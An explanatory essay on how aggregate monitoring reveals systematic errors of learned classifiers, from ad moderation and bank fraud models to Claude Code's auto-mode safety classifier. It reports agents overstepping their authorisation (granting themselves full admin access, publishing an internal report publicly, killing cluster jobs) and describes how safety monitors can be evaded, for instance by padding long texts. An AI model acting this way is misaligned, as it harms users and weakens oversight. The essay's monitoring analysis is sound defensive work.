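# Finding the systematic errors of learned classifiers by monitoring decisions in aggregate

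## What a classifier's errors are and how they are usually checked

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, which in the simplest case are allowed and blocked. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts may stay up, and banks use them to stop suspicious payments. Developers of AI systems use them to check conversations, or the commands that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to execute. Many classifiers are learned. Developers collect examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and a training procedure fits a boundary between the two groups, so nobody writes out the conditions for blocking an item. A large trained model that judges items against a policy is also a learned classifier.

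Every such classifier makes mistakes. Some follow no pattern, but others recur on one kind of item, and people who gain from them can send more of that kind. Finding these recurring mistakes relies heavily on monitoring decisions in aggregate, including how many items the classifier flags, what kinds of items they are, and how often a check finds the decision wrong.

The example here is an invented website for small ads, where users post 1,000,000 ads a day. The site forbids offers of counterfeit goods, and a learned classifier flags 1% of the ads, or 10,000, which the site takes down before anyone sees them. This proportion is plausible, since TikTok removed roughly 0.4% of the videos that users published in the second quarter of 2026 (about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion), according to allAfrica's news report *Kenya*.

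### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The classifier gives each ad a score, here between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the ad resembles the forbidden examples. The site has chosen a threshold of 0.9, so the classifier flags every ad that scores 0.9 or above and passes the rest.

Each decision then has one of four outcomes. A counterfeit ad that the classifier flags is a true positive, and a harmless ad that it passes is a true negative. The two errors are the false positive, a harmless ad that the classifier flags, and the false negative, a violating ad that it passes. Suppose that the day's ads divide up like this:

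| | Violates the policy | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 (true positives) | 2,000 (false positives) | 10,000 |
| Passed | 12,000 (false negatives) | 978,000 (true negatives) | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three measures follow from the table. Prevalence is the share of all items that violate the policy, here 2% (20,000 of 1,000,000). Precision is the share of flagged items that violate it, here 80% (8,000 of 10,000). The miss rate is the share of violating items that the classifier passes, here 60% (12,000 of 20,000). Many authors report its complement, recall, which is 40% here.

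The site's logs contain only the right-hand column of this table, the 10,000 ads flagged and the 990,000 passed. Somebody has to judge ads to fill in the four inner cells.

The miss rate is also called the false-negative rate, but *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses that name for a different quantity, the share of passed items that violate the policy. On the invented site, that share is 12,000 in 990,000, or 1.2%. The miss rate is based on the same 12,000 ads but is about fifty times as large.

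Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure and the least useful one here. The classifier is right about 8,000 + 978,000 ads, so its accuracy is 98.6%, or 99% after rounding, although it misses most of the counterfeit offers. A program that flagged nothing at all would reach 98%. The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of the two kinds of error:

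accuracy = 1 − (prevalence × miss rate) − ((1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 2,000 in 980,000, or 0.2%. Misses reduce accuracy by the miss rate times the prevalence, so they matter less to accuracy when violations are rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, even a classifier that missed every violation would lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

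Wei and colleagues show the effect with a simple filter based on ten telltale words, which they ran on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, some 100,000 of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for a filter that removes nothing.

Companies publish similar pairs of figures. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content and a recall of 0.15%, and Facebook reported 100% and 52%. We cannot tell from these numbers how much violating content either platform missed. *Accounting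 for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify what platforms should compute accuracy from. If a platform counted only the violations it had found, its recall would not account for the violations nobody found.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the invented site lowered its threshold to 0.7, the classifier might flag 25,000 ads, of which 13,000 were counterfeit offers. The miss rate would fall from 60% to 35%, but precision would fall from 80% to 52%, because the site would now remove 12,000 harmless ads. Accuracy would drop slightly, to 98.1%. A team that chose the threshold by accuracy alone would therefore keep the higher one and continue to miss most of the counterfeits. The site has to judge whether catching 5,000 more counterfeits is worth 10,000 more wrongful removals.

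A second version of prevalence counts views instead of items. Suppose the day's ads draw 40 million views. The flagged ads draw none, since the site removes them first, while the 12,000 missed ones draw 200,000 in total. Prevalence by views is then 0.5%. Large platforms tend to publish this version. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring air quality, where regulators look at what percentage of the air is a pollutant. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, defines it as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. If one missed counterfeit ad became popular and drew another 200,000 views, prevalence by views would roughly double, while prevalence by items would stay the same.

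### Scattered and systematic errors

A miss rate of 60% doesn't show which violating ads get through. An error is systematic when it recurs on items that share a property, and the property matters only if errors are more frequent where it is present. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systematic errors from those caused by noise inherent in the process, which it describes as relatively benign. Its toy example is a program that answers questions about pictures and goes wrong on those containing the words "how many", which suggests trouble with counting. The word "ducks" is also common in the questions, but it appears in those answered rightly and wrongly alike, so it doesn't explain the errors.

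Suppose the advertising site can choose between two classifiers, A and B. Of the day's 20,000 counterfeit offers, 12,000 show the brand only in the photograph and 8,000 name it in the text. Each classifier misses 12,000 of the 20,000.

| Where the brand appears | Violating ads | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the photograph | 12,000 | 7,200 (60%) | 11,700 (97.5%) |
| In the text | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 300 (3.75%) |
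| All | 20,000 | 12,000 (60%) | 12,000 (60%) |

A's errors are scattered. It misses six in ten of either kind, and we assume that no other property of an ad affects how likely A is to miss it. B's errors are systematic because it works well on text but makes almost no use of photographs. Both have the same miss rate and, if they flag equally many harmless ads, the same precision and accuracy.

For a seller of counterfeit watches, they are very different. Under A, each new ad has a 60% chance of staying up, whether or not his earlier ads did, so the chance that ten different ads all stay up is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. He could repost an ad that passed, since an identical ad gets an identical score, but the site can stop that with a list of ads it has already identified. Under B, he only needs to keep the brand name out of the text. The chance that ten new ads without it all stay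 up is about 78%, and the trick works for anyone who copies it.

The seller does not need to know how B works, or even that a classifier exists. Sellers whose ads disappear try another wording or give up, while those whose ads stay up post more of the same. Over time, most counterfeit offers are of the kind that B misses. A program that generates variants and keeps the ones B passes produces the same result faster. Boundary exploitation is this repeated use of a region where the classifier wrongly passes items, whether planned or found by trial and error.

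It also changes what the miss rate means, because B's 60% depended on the mix of ads on one particular day. If every seller of counterfeits moved the brand name into the photograph, A would still miss 12,000 of 20,000 offers, but B would miss 19,500, even though B itself had not changed.

Few real classifiers are as simple as either of these. Most make some scattered errors and also have several regions, of different sizes, where errors are concentrated. Much of the work is finding a slice, which is a describable group of items, that identifies such a region. False positives can be systematic too. If the classifier kept flagging honest dealers in second-hand designer bags, the 2,000 wrongful removals a day would repeatedly affect the same few people.

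### Case review and aggregate monitoring

In case review, a reviewer judges decisions one at a time, comparing each ad with the policy and upholding or reversing what the classifier did. At a minute per ad, it would take 21 reviewers to check the 10,000 flagged ads in one eight-hour day, and more than 2,000 to check the full million. Reviewers therefore usually start with items that the classifier has flagged, that users have reported, or whose owners have appealed.

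On social media, the platform's own moderators are the first reviewers. TikTok's automated systems accounted for 97.4% of its video removals in the second quarter of 2026, while its safety specialists handled the more complex and disputed cases, including content users had reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after successful appeals that quarter, as allAfrica also reported.

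Users can also appeal outside the company. The Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, a dispute-settlement body certified under the Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit. The German news site netzpolitik.org gives the figures in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. The centre made more than 10,000 decisions but could examine the disputed content in just under 3,000 of them. In the rest, the platforms did not hand over the content, which means the user wins automatically. Platforms have to consider the centre's decisions but need not follow them.

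Aggregate monitoring means drawing conclusions from rates, distributions and groupings over many decisions. The advertising site might notice that its classifier flagged 10,000 ads on Monday and 7,000 on Tuesday, or that ads with photographs make up a shrinking share of what it flags. These observations describe how the classifier behaves across all the ads it handles, but they don't show whether any particular ad should have stayed up.

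Specialists in measurement and data analysis usually do this work. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta say that human effort in moderation has moved from deciding cases to measuring quality. They say that experts typically audit a random sample of enforcement decisions to measure precision. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence every day from a sample of views, and their system alerts an on-call employee when the weekly figure changes by more than a set amount. Regulators mostly see only the aggregates in the reports that platforms have to publish.

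Banks and AI developers similarly divide the work between case review and aggregate monitoring. At a bank, one fraud analyst does case review when she looks at a stopped payment, telephones the customer and releases the money. Her colleague does aggregate monitoring by tracking the share of approved payments that customers later dispute. At an AI developer, one person may read a flagged conversation to decide whether the user broke the rules, while another compares the share of conversations flagged from week to week or between two versions of the classifier.

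Case review and audits both require somebody to open an ad and judge it, but they differ in how the ad is chosen and how the verdict is used. In case review the verdict determines what happens to the ad, while in an audit it is added to a count, even if the site also corrects any mistake found.

### Reference labels

Every figure in the tables above depends on reference labels, the judgements treated as correct about whether each ad violates the policy. A reference label may come from a policy expert, a vote among several people, or a model whose answers experts have checked. Pinterest uses a large language model to label its daily sample and tests that model against items that its policy specialists have labelled. Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

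"Correct" has a narrow meaning here. For Agarwal and colleagues, a decision is wrong if it departs from the platform's own policy on the same evidence, whatever an outsider might think of that policy. People can still disagree about which decisions are wrong under a given standard. At least ten people judged each of the news-site comments that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic. With a stricter cut-off, many of the same comments would have counted as harmless.

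Reference labels therefore contain errors too. Where violations are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort an estimate. Meta reported an increase in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook for the second quarter of 2024, and attributed it to better training in labelling violations rather than to growth in the content. Label errors can also be systematic. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the classifier, the second reviewer and the auditor may all misread the policy in the same way. On the advertising site, labellers who judged ads by their text alone would put classifier B's miss rate at under 4%.

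## How the errors of learned classifiers differ from those of hand-written rules

Many organisations still block items with hand-written rules. These rules also make systematic errors, often on a large scale. Most of the differences between their errors and those of a learned classifier arise because people can read the rules.

Suppose a bank screens its customers' transfers. For years it has used a single rule, which blocks any transfer over $10,000. It now also has a fraud model, a learned classifier that its analysts trained on two years of past transfers. They labelled a transfer fraudulent if the customer later disputed it, and honest if not.

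### A rule and a model at the same bank

The rule blocks a customer who sends $12,000 for a used car, and it passes a thief who sends $9,000 from a stolen account. Both errors come from the $10,000 limit that somebody wrote into it. Anyone who reads the rule can work out, before the bank has processed any transfers, that it will miss every fraud of $10,000 or less and block every transfer above that, whether fraudulent or honest.

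The United States has a real rule of this type, although it requires financial institutions to report transactions rather than block them. The threshold for reporting cash transactions has been $10,000 in a day since 1972. Some people split up their cash to stay below it, so in 1987 the Treasury added a clause requiring institutions to count related transactions together, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit office.

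If the invented bank copied this clause, it could list in advance the decisions that would change. It would now block transfers by customers who send more than $10,000 in total on one day, and treat everybody else as before. Such a patch can cause errors of its own. Some of the institutions GAO interviewed found the requirements for adding up transactions unclear, and some law enforcement agencies saw no use in large combined reports on unrelated people, but both complaints can be traced to one clause.

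The fraud model is harder to repair. Suppose it is about as simple as a learned classifier can be. It gives a transfer 50 points for a device the customer has not used before, 30 for a recipient the customer has not paid before, and 20 for being made between midnight and 5 a.m. It blocks transfers that reach 60 points. The training procedure set the points, and the analysts chose the threshold.

This model stops most thieves who have stolen a password, because they use their own device and pay a new recipient. It misses a fraud in which a caller poses as the bank's security department and persuades the customer to send the money himself. Such transfers score 30 because few frauds in the training data looked like this and because of how the procedure fitted points to the examples, not because anyone decided to let them through.

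The analysts therefore add several hundred of these phone scams to the training data and retrain the model. Because the victims used their own phones, an unfamiliar device is now a weaker sign of fraud, and a new recipient is a stronger one. The model now gives 40 points for the device, 60 for the recipient and 10 for the time.

| Transfer | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password: new device, new recipient, daytime | 80, blocked | 100, blocked |
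| Phone scam: own device, new recipient, daytime | 30, passed | 60, blocked |
| First rent to a new landlord: own device, new recipient, daytime | 30, passed | 60, blocked |
| Thief buying gift cards: new device, known shop, night | 70, blocked | 50, passed |

The repair works for the phone scam, but the bank now blocks honest tenants and lets through a theft that it used to stop. The scam and the rent payment have identical inputs in this model, so no choice of points could separate them. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned about such side effects in 2015 in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Their principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a change to one input can alter the weights of all the others. They also applied it to training settings, thresholds and the selection of data.

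A model with three yes-or-no features is still readable, because anyone could write down the eight possible combinations and their scores. With 30 such features, there would be more than a billion combinations. Models that process text or images have far more than 30 inputs, most of which have no name. To learn how such a model treats a certain kind of transfer, the bank has to run examples through it and count the errors.

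The errors are also distributed differently. The rule misses every fraud below a single threshold and no others. The model's misses can fall in many separate regions, each defined by a combination of features, and it may catch some of the frauds in each region. For example, it could stop nearly all frauds of $9,000 but miss most frauds that send money to a newly founded charity.

A rule's errors, like a learned classifier's, can change even when nobody edits it. The number of cash reports in the United States rose by about 62% between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, while the threshold stayed at $10,000. GAO names inflation as a possible contributor, though the authorities have also widened the rule's scope over the decades. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.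 But the rule still treats a $12,000 deposit as it did in 1972, whereas a learned classifier can start to classify the same item differently if another system that supplies its inputs changes.

### Where learned errors come from

The bank's first model treated unfamiliar devices as a sign of fraud because, in its training data, the people using them were usually thieves. This sign stopped working once criminals began persuading customers to send the money themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

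In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

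Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their labelled data that they kept out of training. This test can expose a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the test data. Geirhos and colleagues give the real example of a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray images. It worked at the hospitals that had supplied its training data and did surprisingly badly at others. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differed between hospitals.

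Shortcuts remain common in classifiers that protect AI systems. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). When the training and test examples came from the same 18 datasets, one typical classifier had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained it on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, its AUC fell to 0.912.

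Part of the explanation is that eleven of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised where a prompt came from already had the right answer. To find such features, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after the removal of a dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

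A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing, while a value that is negative or close to zero means the feature was useful because of a particular dataset. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close the gap.

Sometimes the training data do not favour the wrong feature, but they do not rule it out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same images. The networks differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged about 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points.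 On heavily pixelated versions, their average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The same team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These models also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, and they found underspecification in every application they tried.

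Underspecification and shortcut learning overlap, but they need different remedies. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the marks improved its results on the training data, so the developers would have had to change the data. When a procedure is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the defect exists, and the developers need an additional test to identify it. At the invented bank, two training runs on the same transfers could produce models that catch the same number of frauds but miss different ones. This can't happen with a hand-written rule, because two copies of it always make the same decisions.

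Learned classifiers also have trouble with rare kinds of item, because training minimises the total error and rare items contribute little to it. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 frauds in the bank's data are invoice frauds, in which a criminal sends a firm a supplier's genuine bill with a different account number. Missing all 40 would raise a model's miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. If the model could catch them only by flagging many legitimate invoices, training would probably produce a model that misses them.

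The same scarcity makes the error hard to measure. D'Amour and colleagues tested how ten models for recognising skin conditions performed on different skin types. One type accounted for only 109 of roughly 4,000 test images, which they considered too few to compare the models reliably on that type.

Finally, a classifier's decisions can change even when the classifier itself does not. In many systems, a language model first turns the text into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents it, and the classifier is a much smaller program that takes this list as input. If the developers update only the language model, the same text produces different numbers, but the classifier still applies its old boundary.

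Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained a classifier on embeddings of reader comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining it. With noise of 0.02 on each number in the embeddings, the AUC fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. But the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%.

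The arithmetic explains why it remained so confident. The classifier computes

score = w · z + b

where z is the embedding, w a list of fitted weights and b a constant. A positive score means toxic, and a score further from zero means higher confidence. Noise ε in the embedding adds w · ε to the score. This is often enough to turn a positive score negative, but it doesn't systematically pull scores towards zero, where the classifier would be unsure.

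Sahoo and colleagues suspect that real updates could do even more damage than their simulation, but there are reasons to doubt this. The simulated noise of 0.02 on each of 896 numbers adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length (0.02 × √896), which is a large disturbance, and a real update changes embeddings less randomly. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the typical size of such changes as unknown. Their preprint shows how a classifier could fail in this way, but not how often this happens.

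The general problem predates embeddings. Sculley and colleagues described a model that uses a signal from another team's system. If the signal is systematically wrong, the model learns to compensate during training, and its accuracy drops when the other team corrects the signal without announcing it. The invented bank might buy a risk rating for each device from a supplier whose ratings ran too high. Its fraud model would have learned to discount them, and would begin to miss frauds on the day the supplier fixed the mistake. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists unannounced updates by a language model's provider among the ways AI systems fail unnoticed, with a typical delay of between a day and several weeks before the operator finds out.

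### Using a gap without understanding it

A thief who wants to get past the bank's rule needs to know only the transfer limit. If the bank keeps it secret, he can find it by halving the range of possible values with each attempt. About 14 transfers are enough to find a limit below $16,000 to the nearest dollar. He then knows exactly what will pass and can tell his associates in a sentence. The bank can describe the gap just as briefly, count the transfers that fall slightly below the limit, and add a clause to the rule to stop them.

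There is no description of the fraud model's gaps. Thieves might find a gap by trial and error, like the counterfeit sellers on the advertising site. After a few weeks, most of their transfers might go out in the early evening, to accounts at small credit unions, with a message about furniture. The thieves might not know which of these details gets the transfers past the model.

This makes a learned gap less dependable for the people who exploit it, because a detail they consider unimportant, or the next retraining, may get their transfers flagged. But the gap is also harder for the bank to fix. The bank may notice that losses are rising without being able to identify the kind of transfer responsible, and it can't write a rule until it does.

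Classifiers that check the prompts and answers of language models have gaps that users could benefit from without understanding them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which comes from the developers of a new classifier, LLaDA-Guard, compares it with several established competitors. The researchers revealed prompts a tenth at a time and recorded the scores. The established classifiers' scores often jumped as soon as a short fragment appeared that looked unsafe. Several of these classifiers also did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long text padded with harmless material. No developer would have written a rule to neglect the beginning of a long text. A user whose long messages happened to get through could keep sending them without learning why.

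### Fixed rules and a classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which the language model Claude writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In its auto mode, fixed rules and a learned classifier decide whether to allow these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mode's three tiers.

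The fixed rules come first. One list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add actions they always want to allow. Another rule allows any edit to files inside the project's folder, because the user can review those edits later with version control, which records every change. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

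The classifier is a language model with a written prompt that tells it how to judge an action. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's comments, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous.

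Anyone who reads the design of the fixed tiers can tell exactly what they will miss. For example, they will always let the agent edit a file in the project's folder, even if the edit ruins the file. But Anthropic had to measure the classifier's errors by testing it on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, invented attempts to leak data, and real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

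| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action passed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action passed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If it represents 9 misses, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses in 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) For the data leaks, 57 misses in 1,000 give an interval of about 4% to 7%. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the classifier seems to be worse at judging overeager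 actions than at recognising leaks.

In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a shared program), and the agent tried to overwrite part of the program's recorded history. The classifier took the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

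A reader of the classifier's prompt would not have predicted this. Under the prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should have blocked these actions. The error lies in how the trained model applies this written instruction. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the prompt, but found no version that did more good than harm. The invented bank had the same difficulty with its phone scams.

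Anthropic's 17% miss rate also depends on which actions were in the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, or 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. They attribute the difference to a different workload and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. As with classifier B on the advertising site, the miss rate applies only to a particular population of items. It also applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier after outside testers attacked it.

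### Where rules do worse

A readable rule is of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that always allows some kind of shell command. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one that allows every command starting with "python". The post doesn't specify whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule.

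A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a user who allows all Python commands just to stop confirming routine tests has allowed almost anything. This error is systematic because the rule passes every harmful Python command. It is also widespread, since thousands of people may write the same rule, and Anthropic found that the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

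Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is running, so that the commands they cover go to the classifier. It identifies them using another list, of rules known to allow too much, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

A learned classifier can also stop actions that no one foresaw when writing the rules. Anthropic describes three incidents from its own offices. In one, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked the action. A rule forbidding that role would also have blocked the administrators who need it. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, the agent was about to shut down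 processes on roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, along with other people's training runs. Anthropic selected these cases, so they show that the classifier can catch unforeseen actions, but not how often it does.

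## Why reviewing cases one at a time misses systematic errors

Nobody can tell from a learned classifier's design what errors it will make, so people have to look for them in its decisions. Most organisations start by reviewing cases one at a time. This corrects many individual mistakes but is a poor way to find systematic ones, for five reasons, some stronger than others.

### Which decisions reach a reviewer

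Reviewers mostly see flagged, reported or appealed items, so an item that the classifier wrongly passed reaches them only if somebody reports it.

Suppose the advertising site switches to a better classifier, which misses only 10% of the 20,000 counterfeit offers posted each day. It flags 20,000 ads a day, 18,000 of them correctly. But it misses 60% of the 1,000 counterfeit perfume ads posted each day. A reviewer who checks 500 randomly chosen flagged ads will see about ten for counterfeit perfume, all correctly flagged. She might conclude that the classifier is good at recognising counterfeit perfume, even though it misses 600 of these ads every day.

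Appeals don't correct this, because a seller whose counterfeit stays up has no reason to appeal. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, describes the same imbalance in government benefits. People who are refused a benefit can appeal, but hardly anyone challenges a benefit that an agency wrongly granted. Many people with a good case don't appeal either, because they have no lawyer or because appealing takes too much effort. The report cites a study in which errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases.

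This matters less when someone notices the error and minds it. A bank's customers usually notice when money is missing, so the bank hears about many of the frauds its model passed, even if only weeks later. But a buyer who knowingly orders a cheap fake perfume has no reason to complain. The site could avoid the problem by having reviewers check a random sample of all its decisions, including the ads it passed, but the other four reasons would still apply.

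### Decisions that look right one at a time

Some ads can reasonably be judged either way. Suppose sellers offer perfume "inspired by" a famous brand, in a similar bottle, and policy experts who studied these ads closely would judge half of them to be counterfeits. If the classifier passes 98 of 100 such ads, it is wrong about at least 48. But a reviewer who upholds every defensible decision will uphold all 98.

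Ho and colleagues' 2021 report describes two US disability judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants. One granted 89% of claims and the other granted 19%. A reader might find any single decision reasonable, but if the two had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 70% of them. If every case has a right answer, one judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them would have been wrong in 35% of cases or more.

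The two percentages don't show which judge was at fault. Ho and colleagues caution that some variation is unavoidable when judges have discretion, and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate further.

The same effect occurred by accident in AI research, with language models as the reviewers. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University preprint, describes a test of whether a reader can tell that an assistant has revealed another customer's data. Xu wrote 40 pairs of values, such as two delivery addresses, with one value belonging to the user and the other to a stranger. Readers were not supposed to be able to tell from a value whose it was. Two advanced language models checked the pairs and approved all 40.

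Xu then counted the pairs where a comparison was possible and found that the stranger's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28. Without bias, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. No single pair was suspicious, since one of two numbers has to be larger. When Xu rebuilt the test without the bias, three of the paper's original findings turned out to be wrong.

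### Rare errors in small samples

Suppose the advertising site now has its reviewers check 500 decisions a week, chosen at random from all ads. Counterfeit perfume makes up 0.1% of the ads and the classifier passes 60% of it, so 0.06% of all decisions are errors of this kind. For one week's sample, this gives:

expected number of such errors = 500 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.3

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^500 ≈ 26%

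chance of at least two ≈ 3.7%

Each week 4,200 missed perfume ads go up, but in about three weeks out of four the reviewers see none of them. When they do see one, it looks like an accident. They would see two in the same week, the minimum that might suggest a pattern, about twice a year.

The same labels contain enough information if the site keeps them and pools them over a year:

| Expected number in the sample | One week | One year |
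|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 500 | 26,000 |
| Counterfeit offers of all kinds | 10 | 520 |
| Counterfeit offers that the classifier missed | 1 | 52 |
| Counterfeit perfume offers | 0.5 | 26 |
| Counterfeit perfume offers that the classifier missed | 0.3 | 16 |

Perfume makes up 5% of the year's counterfeit offers but about 30% of the 52 misses. Anyone who sorted the misses by product would notice this, but reviewers who only correct each ad and move on have no reason to sort them. If five people share the work, each sees about three missed perfume ads in a year, several months apart.

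This argument applies only to rare kinds of item. If counterfeit perfume were ten times as common, about three missed ads would turn up every week, and an attentive reviewer would probably notice. The site could also review more decisions, but to find an average of five missed perfume ads a week, it would have to check about 8,300 decisions, which would occupy three or four full-time reviewers at a minute per ad. The site could afford that for one known problem, but it does not know in advance which kinds of ad to worry about, and some will be much rarer than counterfeit perfume.

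### Reviewers who stop looking

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every error she sees. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people who approved commands one after another overlooked most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on programming tasks in which they had to approve an AI agent's commands. Once in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing harmful could run if the tester approved it.

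The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

The testers also rarely caught what the classifier missed. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

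Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published these figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and their own files and projects were never at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better than 13.6%.

The decline from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, rather than a change in their attention. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to get that far.

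Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, which could be because they are careless or because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. Among sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the model graded only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so neither figure includes harm that those systems missed. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

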